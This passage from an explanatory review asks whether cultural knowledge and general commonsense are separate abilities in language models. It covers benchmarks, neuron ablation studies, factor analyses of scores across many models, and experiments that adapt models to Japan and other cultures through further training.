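# Are cultural knowledge and general commonsense separate abilities in language models?

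## What is meant by cultural knowledge, general commonsense and a separate ability

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and hold a conversation. Most of that text is in English and reflects life in Western countries, so developers who want a model for Indonesia, Kenya or Assam often take an existing one and train it further or give it instructions about local customs. Adapting a model to the knowledge and norms of a country or region is called regional alignment. A practical question is whether a model that has learned how people in the region marry, eat and greet their guests still reasons as well as before about ordinary facts, such as that water freezes and hungry people want food.

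Test scores support the case for regional alignment. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee et al., 2024) tested 16 models on short questions about daily life. The models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Models from non-Western developers tended to do better on their home region. For example, Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best score on China. These scores don't show whether regional alignment would weaken a model's everyday reasoning. If cultural knowledge and everyday reasoning are separate abilities, a developer can change either one with little change in the other, but if they are entangled, changing one reliably changes the other, for better or worse.

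### General and cultural commonsense

The usual starting point is the contrast between general and cultural commonsense in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024). General commonsense is the everyday knowledge and inference that people almost everywhere share, such as that lemons are sour or that a biological mother is older than her child. Cultural commonsense is what the members of one group take for granted and outsiders may not know. For example, wedding dresses are typically red in China, India and Vietnam, but not in Italy or France. The two kinds differ in how many people share them, but people acquire both through everyday life rather than study, and seldom state either because they assume the listener already knows it.

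Cultural knowledge is broader than cultural commonsense. It covers everything a model knows about a group's practices, norms, objects and values, including what its members learn at school. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 publications, divides this knowledge into finer classes, three of which recur in the experiments. Cultural facts are pieces of information, such as that Americans call a rapidly rotating tropical storm a hurricane and Koreans call it a typhoon. Norms are rules that govern how people behave. Values are beliefs about what is desirable, which people rank by importance and use to judge things.

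*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a value and a norm with a Thai example, in which a colleague has presented a project plan full of errors. The value is that avoiding harm or offence to others matters. The norm is that people generally avoid criticising others directly, so the errors call for an indirect hint. The value explains the behaviour but does not determine it, and the results for the three models tested reflected this. Given only the value, the models picked the right one of two options in 82 to 94% of cases, but when they had to write their own advice, only 61 to 75% of it fitted the local norm. Norms also differ in how strict they are. *CultureForest* (2026), another test of cultural norms, separates strict norms, such as the ban on pork in Muslim communities, from customary ones, such as eating with chopsticks in China,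 where a fork is fine in a steakhouse.

None of these distinctions is sharp. Liu and colleagues note that researchers in language processing sometimes use "common sense" and "norms" interchangeably. Some commonsense depends on a language more than on a way of life. *mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether one roasts, broils, grills, toasts or bakes a cake. The question can't be answered in Japanese because all five verbs translate to the same word. A country is also not a natural unit of culture. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), the answers from five regions of India all agreed on only 39.4% of the questions answered in every region.

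### The tests that recur

Researchers often use three tests of cultural knowledge. BLEnD covers food, sports, family, education, holidays and work in 16 countries or regions and 13 languages. CulturalBench, by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), has 1,696 human-written questions on 45 regions and 17 topics. Its easy version is multiple choice, while its hard version requires the model to judge each of a question's four options true or false and get all four right. NormAd gives the model a scene from daily life, and the model must judge whether the behaviour in it is acceptable in a given country.

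The usual tests of general commonsense are CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible answer, with questions built from ConceptNet, a large graph that links everyday words and phrases by relations such as "used for" or "causes". HellaSwag describes a scene and asks for its natural continuation. Both tests include some cultural content. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) cites a CommonsenseQA item that asks in which island country ferrets are popular, with Great Britain as the answer. A model that lost only its cultural knowledge would therefore lose some points on CommonsenseQA.

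### Four meanings of "separate"

Researchers who call two abilities separate may have any of four things in mind, and each leads to a different kind of experiment.

| Meaning of "separate" | What separation predicts | What entanglement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores vary independently across models | A model's rank on general commonsense is a poor guide to its rank on cultural knowledge | The same models lead and trail on both |
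| Different training data drive each ability | Cultural data raise cultural scores and leave general scores about where they were | Cultural data also move general scores, down or up |
| Different parts of the network carry each ability | The neurons that contribute most to cultural answers contribute little to general ones | The two sets of neurons largely overlap |
| One ability can suffer damage without the other | Some damage lowers only cultural scores, and other damage lowers only general scores | Whatever damage lowers one also lowers the other |

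The table's rows can support different conclusions. Scores can rise together across models without shared machinery, because size and better training improve almost everything. Chiu and colleagues found that larger models mostly beat smaller ones of the same family on CulturalBench, and the same is usually true of other tests. Location can also mislead, because a researcher may be able to find a norm in a network's internal state that the network doesn't use when it answers, as Arif and colleagues stress. This is why the third row covers neurons that contribute to answers, and why damage, which tests what the network needs, has its own row.

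The second row matters most to a developer, since most regional alignment happens through training. The other three rows can explain a loss or help to avoid it, but distinct neurons for culture would be of little use to the developer if every practical way of teaching the model local customs made it worse at everyday inference.

### How further training can cost a model something

Developers train a finished model further in two main ways. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, selected dataset, such as several thousand questions and answers about local etiquette. Continual pre-training uses a large body of raw text, often in one language, and resembles the model's original training. Both adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on the new material. Ordinary training rewards only this improvement, so abilities that the new material does not exercise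 can decay if they depend on weights that change. Researchers call a severe loss of this sort catastrophic forgetting. Interference is the broader term for any loss in one ability caused by training or editing aimed at another, and transfer is the corresponding gain.

Yamamoto and colleagues showed, in one small case, that training a model on general English comprehension can make it lose cultural knowledge, the opposite of the forgetting that worries regional developers. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on two tests of English comprehension, changing only about a tenth of its weights. In one version they trained the modules (blocks of weights) with the most neurons important for cultural answers, and in the other they trained modules with none. Comprehension scores improved in both versions, but cultural scores fell in the first and barely changed in the second.

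The damage differed between the two versions even though the data were the same. A loss after a single training run is therefore weak evidence that two abilities are entangled, because it may reflect which weights the training changed or how much it changed them. Entanglement in the sense that matters would show up as a loss, or a gain, across many reasonable ways of training.

### Why damage to one side is weak evidence

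The logic of the fourth row comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain injuries affect the mind. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) explains it. If an injury to one brain region disrupts one function and spares another, the result is a single dissociation. This does not establish that the two functions rely on different machinery, because moderate damage to a shared resource could disrupt a harder task and spare an easier one. A double dissociation adds a second patient, in whom an injury elsewhere disrupts the second function and spares the first. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension.

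To see why the second case helps so much, suppose a model's cultural score C and general score G both depend on a single resource s, such as the overall health of the network, and that neither score falls when s rises.

- Damage 1 lowers C and leaves G alone. This is possible with a single resource if the general test is so easy that a moderate drop in s does not affect the score.
- Damage 2 lowers G and leaves C alone. Now C is lower after damage 1 than after damage 2, so s must be lower after damage 1. But G is lower after damage 2 than after damage 1, so s must be lower after damage 2.

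No value of s satisfies both, which rules out the single resource. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove a result of this form for experiments on visual awareness in which one measure rises while another falls. They add that researchers who use this pattern don't have to show that one of the scores did not change at all, which is hard to do with noisy data.

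In language models, the counterpart of an injury is ablation, which means switching off chosen parts of the network. Yamamoto and colleagues ablated the neurons that mattered most for cultural questions, fewer than 1% of the total. In Gemma 3 12B, the score on BLEnD fell from 64% to 38%, while the score on CommonsenseQA fell only from 80% to 75%. This is a single dissociation, and an imperfect one, because in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, CommonsenseQA fell by 25 points as well. Switching off the same number of random neurons did little harm to either model's BLEnD score, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the researchers did not run the reverse test, which would switch off neurons that serve general commonsense and check whether cultural knowledge survives. Without it, cultural answers may just be easier to disrupt than commonsense ones.

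Researchers do not always find the reverse pattern when they look for it. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), researchers switched off each hidden unit of a small network in turn and counted the network's errors on real and invented words. Switching off nearly any unit harmed performance on both kinds of word about equally. Where the harm was uneven, it was always greater for the same kind of word, so they found only a single dissociation.

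A double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate modules, meaning self-contained units that each do one job. Many neuropsychologists once thought it did, but *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes how contested that assumption has become. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks that have no separable components. Plaut and Shallice showed this in 1993, in an early demonstration that *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) recalls, by producing crossed deficits through graded damage to a small artificial network without separate modules. This matters less for regional alignment than for theories of the brain, because a developer needs to know only that either ability can change while the other holds steady.

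Choosing the tests is the harder problem. Damasceno reports advice from studies of epilepsy, where surgeons want to distinguish damage in the left temporal lobe, which handles memory for words, from damage in the right, which handles memory for faces and places. The advice is to use two tests that differ sharply in their material but match in everything else, including the kind of remembering they require. BLEnD and CommonsenseQA fall far short of that standard because they differ in topic, difficulty and style of question, and the ferret example shows that even their topics overlap.

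### The main positions

Some researchers doubt that the two abilities can be separated at all. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which extracts chains of everyday inferences about five countries from a model, describes culture and commonsense reasoning as "deeply intertwined" and commonsense as grounded in cultural experience "rather than universal logic". An older survey, *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022), leans the same way when it counts "common ground", the shared knowledge with which people reason and communicate, as part of culture. This is hard to dispute as a description of human life. A host who sets a wrapped present aside to open later draws on both local custom and a general understanding of guests and gifts. The implications for a model's internals are less clear. Much of the commonsense discussed in these papers is cultural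 by definition, and Tonga and colleagues asked their annotators to mark which inferences were specific to a country and which were universal. People can evidently make this distinction, at least roughly, but whether a network also makes it is an empirical question.

The opposing view, that the two abilities are separate, relies on evidence from neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues studied six open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters (learned weights) and conclude that the neurons they found mainly encode cultural concepts, not general commonsense. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many cultural representations are in different parts of a model from those that encode language, though with some overlap. This second finding doesn't show that cultural knowledge is separate from general commonsense, because a model could keep culture apart from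 language and still use the same neurons for culture and commonsense.

A third position is that cultural knowledge may be separate from general commonsense, while reasoning with that knowledge depends on general ability. A model may store separately the fact that gifts stay wrapped in Indonesia, and still need general inference to work out what a host should do at a particular party. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model might have knowledge of a difference in norms and not apply it. *CultureForest* supports this distinction with stronger models than most of the neuron studies use. Among the leading models it tested, GPT-5.2 had the least knowledge of the relevant norms but scored highest at judging which behaviours fitted them. Arif and colleagues found the reverse in three open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, which often abandoned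 a correct answer about a country when the prompt stated a false norm. When the researchers blocked the false statement inside the network, the correct answer returned in most cases, which shows that the knowledge was still in the model.

This third view seems the most plausible, and it would explain why the other two camps can both point to evidence. *CultureForest* and Arif and colleagues show that knowing a norm is different from using it, but neither measured general commonsense as well. It is therefore still a guess that using a norm relies on the same mechanisms as everyday inference. Developers most need to know whether it does, because training a model to apply local norms would then also change how it reasons about everything else.

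## Comparisons of scores across many models

The simplest way to look for separate abilities is to give many existing models the same tests and see which scores rise and fall together across models. This requires no training and can cover dozens of models. But the models differ in size, training text and developer all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these differences makes two scores move together.

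### From a table of scores to a few factors

Nineteen tests make 171 pairs, which is too many to compare by eye, so researchers look for a few underlying factors that explain most of the variation in scores. They often use principal component analysis (PCA).

1. Put the scores in a table with one row for each model and one column for each test.
2. Standardise each column, by subtracting the test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has the same spread.
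3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. The result is a square matrix, R.
4. Decompose the matrix as R = UΛUᵀ. Each column of U is a principal component, a list of weights with one weight per test, whose squares add up to 1. The matching number in Λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance along that component. Dividing it by the number of tests gives the component's share of all the variation.
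5. Read the weights, which researchers call loadings. A test with a large loading contributes heavily to the component, and a test with a loading near zero has little to do with it.

The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

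Suppose scores on two tests correlate at 0.8. The first component from PCA is then the sum of the scores, with an eigenvalue of 1.8 and 90% of the variation, and the second is their difference, with an eigenvalue of 0.2 and the other 10%. PCA returns two uncorrelated components even though the tests measure nearly the same thing. A second component is therefore not evidence of a second ability until one checks how large it is and which tests load on it.

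*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines construct validity, a term from psychology, as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is meant to measure. Two checks bear on it. Tests have convergent validity if those meant to measure the same ability correlate strongly, and discriminant validity if those meant to measure different abilities correlate weakly. A claim that cultural knowledge is separate from general commonsense needs both. Two tests of cultural knowledge should correlate strongly with each other, as should two tests of commonsense, but the cultural tests should correlate only weakly with the commonsense tests.

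### Thirty-five models and two large factors

In the broadest study of this kind, *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) gave ten Japanese and nine English tests to 35 open models of 6 to 72 billion parameters. These included English models such as Llama and Mistral, multilingual models, fifteen English models that developers had trained further on Japanese text, and five Japanese models trained from scratch. The researchers used only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that differences in scores would reflect the text the models were trained on.

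Models' English and Japanese scores correlated strongly on school subjects (0.91), arithmetic (0.94) and programming (0.98), partly because the Japanese versions of those tests are translations of the English ones. Scores on JEMHopQA and NIILC, which test knowledge about Japan with encyclopaedic questions, correlated weakly with most other scores, and NIILC correlated negatively with most of the English tests. Scores on translation from English into Japanese also did not follow the pattern of strong correlations.

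In a principal component analysis (PCA) of scores from all 35 models, the first component accounted for 65.2% of the variation. Nearly every test contributed to it about equally, including Japanese commonsense and reading comprehension, so Saito and colleagues interpreted it as general ability. The second component accounted for 15.4% and had large loadings on JEMHopQA, NIILC and translation into Japanese. The third accounted for 7.0% and reflected arithmetic and programming.

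The researchers repeated the analysis on only the 20 models trained from scratch, to check whether the further-trained ones had produced the result. The first two components then accounted for 65.6% and 17.0% of the variation. The table gives the loadings from this second analysis for six of the tests. If all 19 tests contributed equally to a component, each would have a loading of 0.23.

| Test | Content | First component | Second component |
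|---|---|---|---|
| JCommonsenseQA | Everyday commonsense, in Japanese | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday commonsense, in English | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, in English | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| JEMHopQA | Encyclopaedic facts, in Japanese | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| NIILC | Encyclopaedic facts, in Japanese | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| WMT20 en-ja | Translation of news into Japanese | 0.03 | 0.54 |

These loadings can also be used to approximate the correlation between any two tests, which gives a check that does not depend on how PCA splits the variation. The correlation equals the sum, over all components, of the eigenvalue times the two tests' loadings. The first four components account for almost 93% of the variation, so summing over those four gives a close approximation.

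- JCommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, the two commonsense tests, correlate at about 0.8.
- JEMHopQA and NIILC, the two tests of knowledge about Japan, also correlate at about 0.8.
- The four correlations between a commonsense test and a Japan test all lie between about −0.2 and 0.2.

This is close to the textbook pattern of convergent and discriminant validity. It is also stronger evidence than the two components themselves, because PCA always produces uncorrelated components but does not change the correlations between the tests.

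The gap between NIILC and JCommonsenseQA must have more to do with Japan or the Japanese language than with the format of the tests. NIILC tests recall by requiring a free answer from memory, while JCommonsenseQA tests recognition by offering five options. But TriviaQA also tests recall, and it loads on the general component with the commonsense tests.

TriviaQA also shows how English-centred the "general" component is. One of its questions asks which ocean Miami Beach borders. This is local knowledge for a Floridian, as a question about Osaka Bay would be for someone in Osaka, but it falls under the general component because nearly all the models were trained on a great deal of English text.

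### Compute spent on one language

Saito and colleagues then asked what drives each component. The computation needed to train a model is commonly estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads. They defined the computing budget for a single language l as N × D_l, where D_l is the number of tokens in that language. They estimated that Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 billion Japanese tokens and 14,250 billion English ones. Llama 3 Swallow 8B, a version trained further on Japanese, had 115 billion Japanese tokens in total. Its Japanese budget is almost eight times as large, while its English budget is the same.

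Scores on the two components correlated with different budgets. Scores on the general component correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the English budget and at 0.94 with that of the total budget. Scores on the Japanese component correlated at 0.78 with the logarithm of the Japanese budget, but only at 0.16 with that of the English budget and 0.19 with that of the total. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of the Japanese budget goes with roughly the same gain in the Japanese component.

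Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, found similar results with newer models of up to 32 billion parameters. They averaged three tests of Japanese cultural understanding: NIILC, the JAQKET quiz set, and the Japanese culture questions in JMMLU, an exam-style test. They also averaged two tests whose content should not depend on language, one of school mathematics and one of academic subjects, both translated into Japanese. The cultural average rose with the logarithm of the compute used for Japanese, with an R² of 0.57, so the trend line accounts for 57% of the variation between models. The other average rose with the logarithm of total compute, with an R² of 0.60. The cultural result is close to that of Saito and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.78, or an R² of about 0.61.

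Both studies had to estimate how much Japanese text most of the models were trained on, because few developers publish this figure. Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted how often each language appeared. For Llama 2, which has published figures, the estimated ranking of languages roughly matched the published one, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. The estimated amounts may still be wrong. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 274 billion Japanese tokens, about 18 times what Saito and colleagues assume for the closely related Llama 3 8B. The broad finding that Japanese text drives knowledge about Japan probably holds despite errors of that size, but the exact slope may be wrong.

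Takase and Honda conclude that continual pre-training is no more efficient than training from scratch, because the gain in cultural scores is only what the extra Japanese compute would produce anyway. One comparison in their data seems to count against this. Swallow, a further-trained Llama 3.1, averages 70 on the three cultural tests, while LLM-jp-3.1-13B, whose training included a large amount of Japanese from the start, averages 67. By the paper's token estimates, Swallow used about a third as much Japanese compute. Its Japanese data may have been better, or Llama's far larger English training may have helped it learn from the Japanese text. In the second case, general ability would be contributing to cultural knowledge, and comparing finished models can't detect that kind of entanglement.

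### The same model before and after Japanese training

Comparing a model before and after further training removes some of these problems, because its size and original training stay the same. Takase and Honda tested four such pairs of models. The mathematics test, MGSM, has the same 250 problems in each language.

| Starting model and further-trained model | Japanese tokens added | NIILC | Mathematics in English | Mathematics in Japanese |
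|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → Swallow | 210 billion | 30.7 → 58.3 | 78.8 → 76.8 | 53.2 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → bakeneko | 18 billion | 35.4 → 32.3 | 92.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → ABEJA | 70 billion | 26.8 → 42.5 | 87.2 → 90.8 | 76.0 → 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → ELYZA | 20 billion | 26.8 → 36.2 | 87.2 → 61.6 | 76.0 → 69.2 |

Swallow gained knowledge of Japan with little or no loss in English, as a regional developer would hope. Its NIILC score almost doubled and its JAQKET score rose from 27.5 to 65.5. Its English mathematics score fell by two points, or five problems out of 250, which is well within chance. Its score on the English academic test barely changed, from 43.5 to 43.0, and its scores on both language-agnostic tests improved in Japanese. Bakeneko was trained on the least additional Japanese text and gained almost no knowledge of Japan.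 Its English academic score rose by nearly 11 points, but the comparison favors it because its starting point was a base model and its developers also trained it to follow instructions.

ABEJA learned a good deal about Japan, but its score on Japanese mathematics fell by 43 points. ELYZA's score on English mathematics fell by 26 points. Taken alone, either drop would look like evidence that local knowledge had displaced the ability to reason.

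A further experiment makes that unlikely. Takase and Honda varied the language in which the models worked out their answers. ABEJA solved 32.8% of the Japanese problems when it worked in Japanese but 83.2% when it worked in English, compared with 71.2% for its starting model working in English. On the English problems, its score fell from 90.8% when it worked in English to 39.2% when it worked in Japanese. ABEJA can therefore still do the mathematics but has trouble writing out solutions in Japanese, perhaps even just with the format of its answers. ELYZA's results are odder. When it worked in English, it solved only 61.6% of the English problems but 80.0% of the Japanese versions, so it had clearly not forgotten the mathematics either.

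Testing a regional model in only one language, with one way of answering, can show a collapse in scores that has little to do with the underlying skill. Comparing the pairs can't identify the cause, because the developers of all four Japanese models also trained them to follow instructions after training them on Japanese text, each with its own data, and any of those steps could have caused the collapse. Experiments that change one thing at a time are better suited to finding the cause.

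### Do two factors mean two abilities?

Because PCA forces its components to be uncorrelated, Saito and colleagues also ran a factor analysis that allows the factors to correlate. A Japanese factor appeared again, and it included knowledge of Japan and translation. But JCommonsenseQA now shared a separate factor with a Japanese reading test, which the researchers treat as a residual that is hard to interpret. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.79 with the logarithm of the English training budget and only 0.24 with that of the Japanese budget, and several models with a lot of Japanese training scored low on it. The factor therefore isn't knowledge of Japan, and this analysis, like the PCA, separates commonsense in Japanese from knowledge of facts about Japan.

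Model size is a more serious problem for the general factor. Kearns argues that size predicts performance so strongly that the dominant factor in such analyses tends to be little more than a proxy for it. *LLMに日本語テキストを学習させる意義* (齋藤, 水木 and colleagues, 2024), the slides from a Japanese conference talk on the 35-model study, notes that scores on the first component seem to rise with the number of parameters. So the correlation of about 0.8 between Japanese and English commonsense may mean only that bigger models do better on both. This weakens the case that commonsense is one ability across languages, but size does not explain why knowledge of Japan doesn't follow the same pattern.

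The choice of models explains that better. The logarithm of a model's Japanese budget is the logarithm of its total budget plus the logarithm of the Japanese share of its training text:

log(N × D_ja) = log(N × D) + log(D_ja / D)

If every model had the same share of Japanese in its training text, the last term would be a constant, and the Japanese budget would rise in proportion to the total. Knowledge of Japan and commonsense would then improve together, and PCA would probably find one large factor. Saito and colleagues found two because the share of Japanese in their models' training text ranged from almost none to about half, and because the Japanese models trained from scratch were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In a sample of leading multilingual models with similar mixes of text, the two abilities could easily look like one. The advantage of larger models on CulturalBench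 is consistent with this.

Saito and colleagues left out each model in turn to check that no single one was responsible for the loadings. This check is limited because 11 of the 35 models are Llama 2 or further-trained versions of it, so removing one leaves the others in. The analysis without further-trained models is a better check, but only ten of its models had usable figures for the Japanese budget.

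The two abilities are still separate in the sense that they respond to different training text, which fits the second meaning of "separate" in the earlier table as much as the first. If a developer changes the share of Japanese text in the training data, knowledge of Japan will tend to change with it, while commonsense depends mostly on the total amount of text. The correlations don't show whether the network uses the same parts for both.

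Saito and colleagues conclude that Japanese text is unnecessary for commonsense, but they acknowledge that earlier work on single models contrasts with this. They surveyed 15 studies of models adapted to languages such as Basque, Korean and Hindi. Of the nine that looked at commonsense reasoning, eight reported a gain from training on the local language and one reported no change, though developers who publish a new model have some reason to choose tests on which it does well. The two findings can both be true, since English or total compute may be the best predictor of commonsense across dozens of models, while a model that reads Korean poorly still gains on commonsense questions in Korean once it reads the language better.

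The largest gap is that none of the 19 tests was designed to measure cultural commonsense, which is closer to knowing where in a house to take off one's shoes than to knowing facts learned at school or looked up. Two sample questions show the kind of facts tested. The one from NIILC, in the slides by 齋藤 and colleagues, is who founded Keio University. The one from JEMHopQA is which castle housed the government of the domain ruled by Shimazu Narioki, a nineteenth-century lord. JCommonsenseQA doesn't fill the gap, judging by its sample question, which is about the word for smoking tobacco and has "telephone", "meal" and "Buddha" among the wrong answers. Takase and Honda have no commonsense test, so their language-agnostic scores cover only mathematics and academic subjects.

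Scores on everyday customs could load on either component. If Japanese writers mention customs mainly in Japanese, as with the history of a minor castle, these scores should follow the Japanese budget. But English speakers write far more about Japanese manners than about Shimazu Narioki, so a large English model may learn many of the customs anyway. Adding BLEnD-style questions written for Japan to the 35-model table would show which component the scores load on.

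## Training models on cultural data and testing what they lose

The most direct way to find out what a model loses when it learns about a culture is to give it the same general tests before and after training it on cultural data. Most such studies fine-tune models on between a few hundred and several hundred thousand examples, far less text than was used in the Japanese continual pre-training described in the previous section.

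Some researchers report that cultural training improved general reasoning, while others report that it made general reasoning worse. These results are hard to interpret because the cultural data differ from the earlier training data in language, format and quality as well as topic, and any of these differences can change a general score.

### Reports of no loss, or of a gain

Two early studies used GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) started with 50 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of people's beliefs. One is whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The researchers used GPT-4 to reword each question in ten ways and paired every version with the answer typical of one culture. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, for about $6 per model.

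To check for forgetting, they tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks. For BIG-Bench Hard, they used 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. They report that most scores held steady and some improved, including on BIG-Bench Hard.

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), a second study by much the same team, used more varied data. The team had GPT-3.5 play both sides of conversations between an English-speaking character and characters from other cultures. They extracted 41,000 training examples from the conversations and fine-tuned eight models, one per culture. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models again generally matched or beat the original GPT-3.5.

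Neither test is aimed at everyday commonsense. *CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested it more directly, with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first stage of training, each model learned to improve its own earlier answers to cultural questions, given a critique of what each answer had missed or got wrong. This stage used 25,344 examples in English and 20,140 in other languages. In the second stage, the model learned to prefer the better answer in each of 16,334 pairs. The table shows scores before and after training, with CulturalBench as the measure of cultural knowledge.

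| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 70.1 → 73.1 | 80.3 → 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | 71.5 → 72.7 | 75.9 → 77.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | 36.8 → 38.7 | 47.0 → 47.1 |
| CulturalBench | 66.5 → 73.1 | 68.9 → 72.9 |

All eight scores rose, though Qwen's gains on CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro are too small to be meaningful. If these results hold, a developer can add a fair amount of cultural knowledge to a small model without hurting its commonsense.

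Models that also take images show a similar pattern. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 million questions about pictures of culturally significant people, places and objects. Its score rose from 66.0 to 81.1 on recognising such entities and from 42.0 to 46.7 on a multilingual school-exam test. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, fine-tuned several models on a dataset covering 188 countries and regions, and likewise report no significant loss on general image benchmarks. These tests are only weak evidence about commonsense in text, but they make it less likely that the result for Llama and Qwen was specific to one training recipe.

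### Does cultural data improve reasoning?

Li and colleagues suggest in both of their papers that there may be "latent relations" between cultural data and general benchmarks, so that training on culture helps reasoning. Feng and colleagues claim more firmly that cultural knowledge improves general reasoning. This could be true if applying a norm takes everyday inference, as the third position in the opening section holds. Practice with norms would then also be practice with inference, and the two abilities would be entangled.

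But good instruction data on almost any subject might have produced the same gains. In the *CulFiT* experiment, the critiques trained the model to read an answer closely and correct it, a skill that is useful well beyond culture. Feng and colleagues found that leaving out the critiques lowered Llama's score on their own cultural test from 72.9 to 68.6, while leaving out the non-English data lowered it only to 70.8. So the form of the examples mattered a good deal even for cultural questions. Those comparisons used cultural tests, so they don't show whether the critiques also caused the gain on CommonsenseQA.

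In the same study, Feng and colleagues also tested Llama on 150 exam questions, on subjects such as world religions and sociology, in English and 14 other languages. After training, its English score barely changed, from 49.6 to 50.1, but its score in the other languages rose from 52.0 to 62.5. If the model had learned new facts about religion or society, it should have improved in English too, so it more likely got better at answering questions in the other languages.

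An even simpler possible explanation for the GPT-3.5 results is that fine-tuning made the model hedge less. Answers in the *CultureLLM* training data are short verdicts such as "strongly agree". Li and colleagues noticed that the original GPT-3.5 often hedged or said it needed more context to judge, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a clear answer. A model that stops hedging will score higher on any test that requires a definite answer, whether or not it reasons better. This seems more plausible than the model learning logic from 500 reworded opinion-poll questions.

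A control would separate these explanations. The researchers would train a second copy of the same model on an equal amount of non-cultural data, with the same languages, format and source of answers. The effect of the cultural content is then the difference between the two changes:

(G_cultural − G_before) − (G_control − G_before) = G_cultural − G_control

Here G is the score on a general test. The starting score cancels out, so the effect of the cultural content is the difference between the two trained models' scores. Llama scored 73.1 on CommonsenseQA after cultural training, three points above its starting score. If a control model had reached 75, the cultural content would have lowered the score by about two points relative to the control. If the control had stayed at 70, the cultural content would account for nearly all of the gain.

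Neither Li and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report such a control for their general tests. The closest comparison is in *CulturePark*, where Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data that GPT models had written directly, without the simulated conversations. But those data were also cultural, and the test was detecting harmful content. The claim that cultural data improves reasoning is therefore unproven, although training on it did not visibly lower scores on these general tests.

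### Why a filter for culture also filters out mathematics

The clearest report of a loss is *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. They first measured how much cultural content appears in the training data at each stage. They had a language model label 5.6 million texts and prompts from public datasets, and counted as cultural anything that involved customs, values, social behaviour, stereotypes or culturally specific things such as foods and holidays.

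| Stage of training | Dataset | Cultural share of all items | Cultural share within humanities and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on web text | CulturaX | 65% | 88% |
| Instruction fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 49% |
| Training on preferred answers | UltraFeedback | 18% | 36% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% |

Sahu and colleagues call this a funnel, because the cultural content shrinks after pre-training. The overall share doesn't fall at every step, since it is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci. Much of the drop comes from a shift to mathematics, which makes up about 42% of the labelled Dolci prompts and 89% of the OpenThoughts prompts. But the cultural share also falls within the humanities, so the shift to mathematics doesn't explain the whole drop.

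The exact percentages may be unreliable. The researchers labelled whole documents for pre-training but only the user's prompts for the later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. Three human annotators also disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These problems are too small to explain a fall from 65% to under 1%, but they might explain the difference between 12% and 18%.

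The count also shows that filtering for cultural prompts would remove most of the mathematics. Only 3.4% of Dolci's mathematics prompts are cultural, compared with 49% of its humanities prompts. If a developer kept only the cultural prompts, mathematics would fall from 42% to about 12% of the data. A model trained on the remaining prompts would get more cultural data and far less mathematics, so a drop in its mathematics score could come from either change.

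### Training on the cultural part of a dataset

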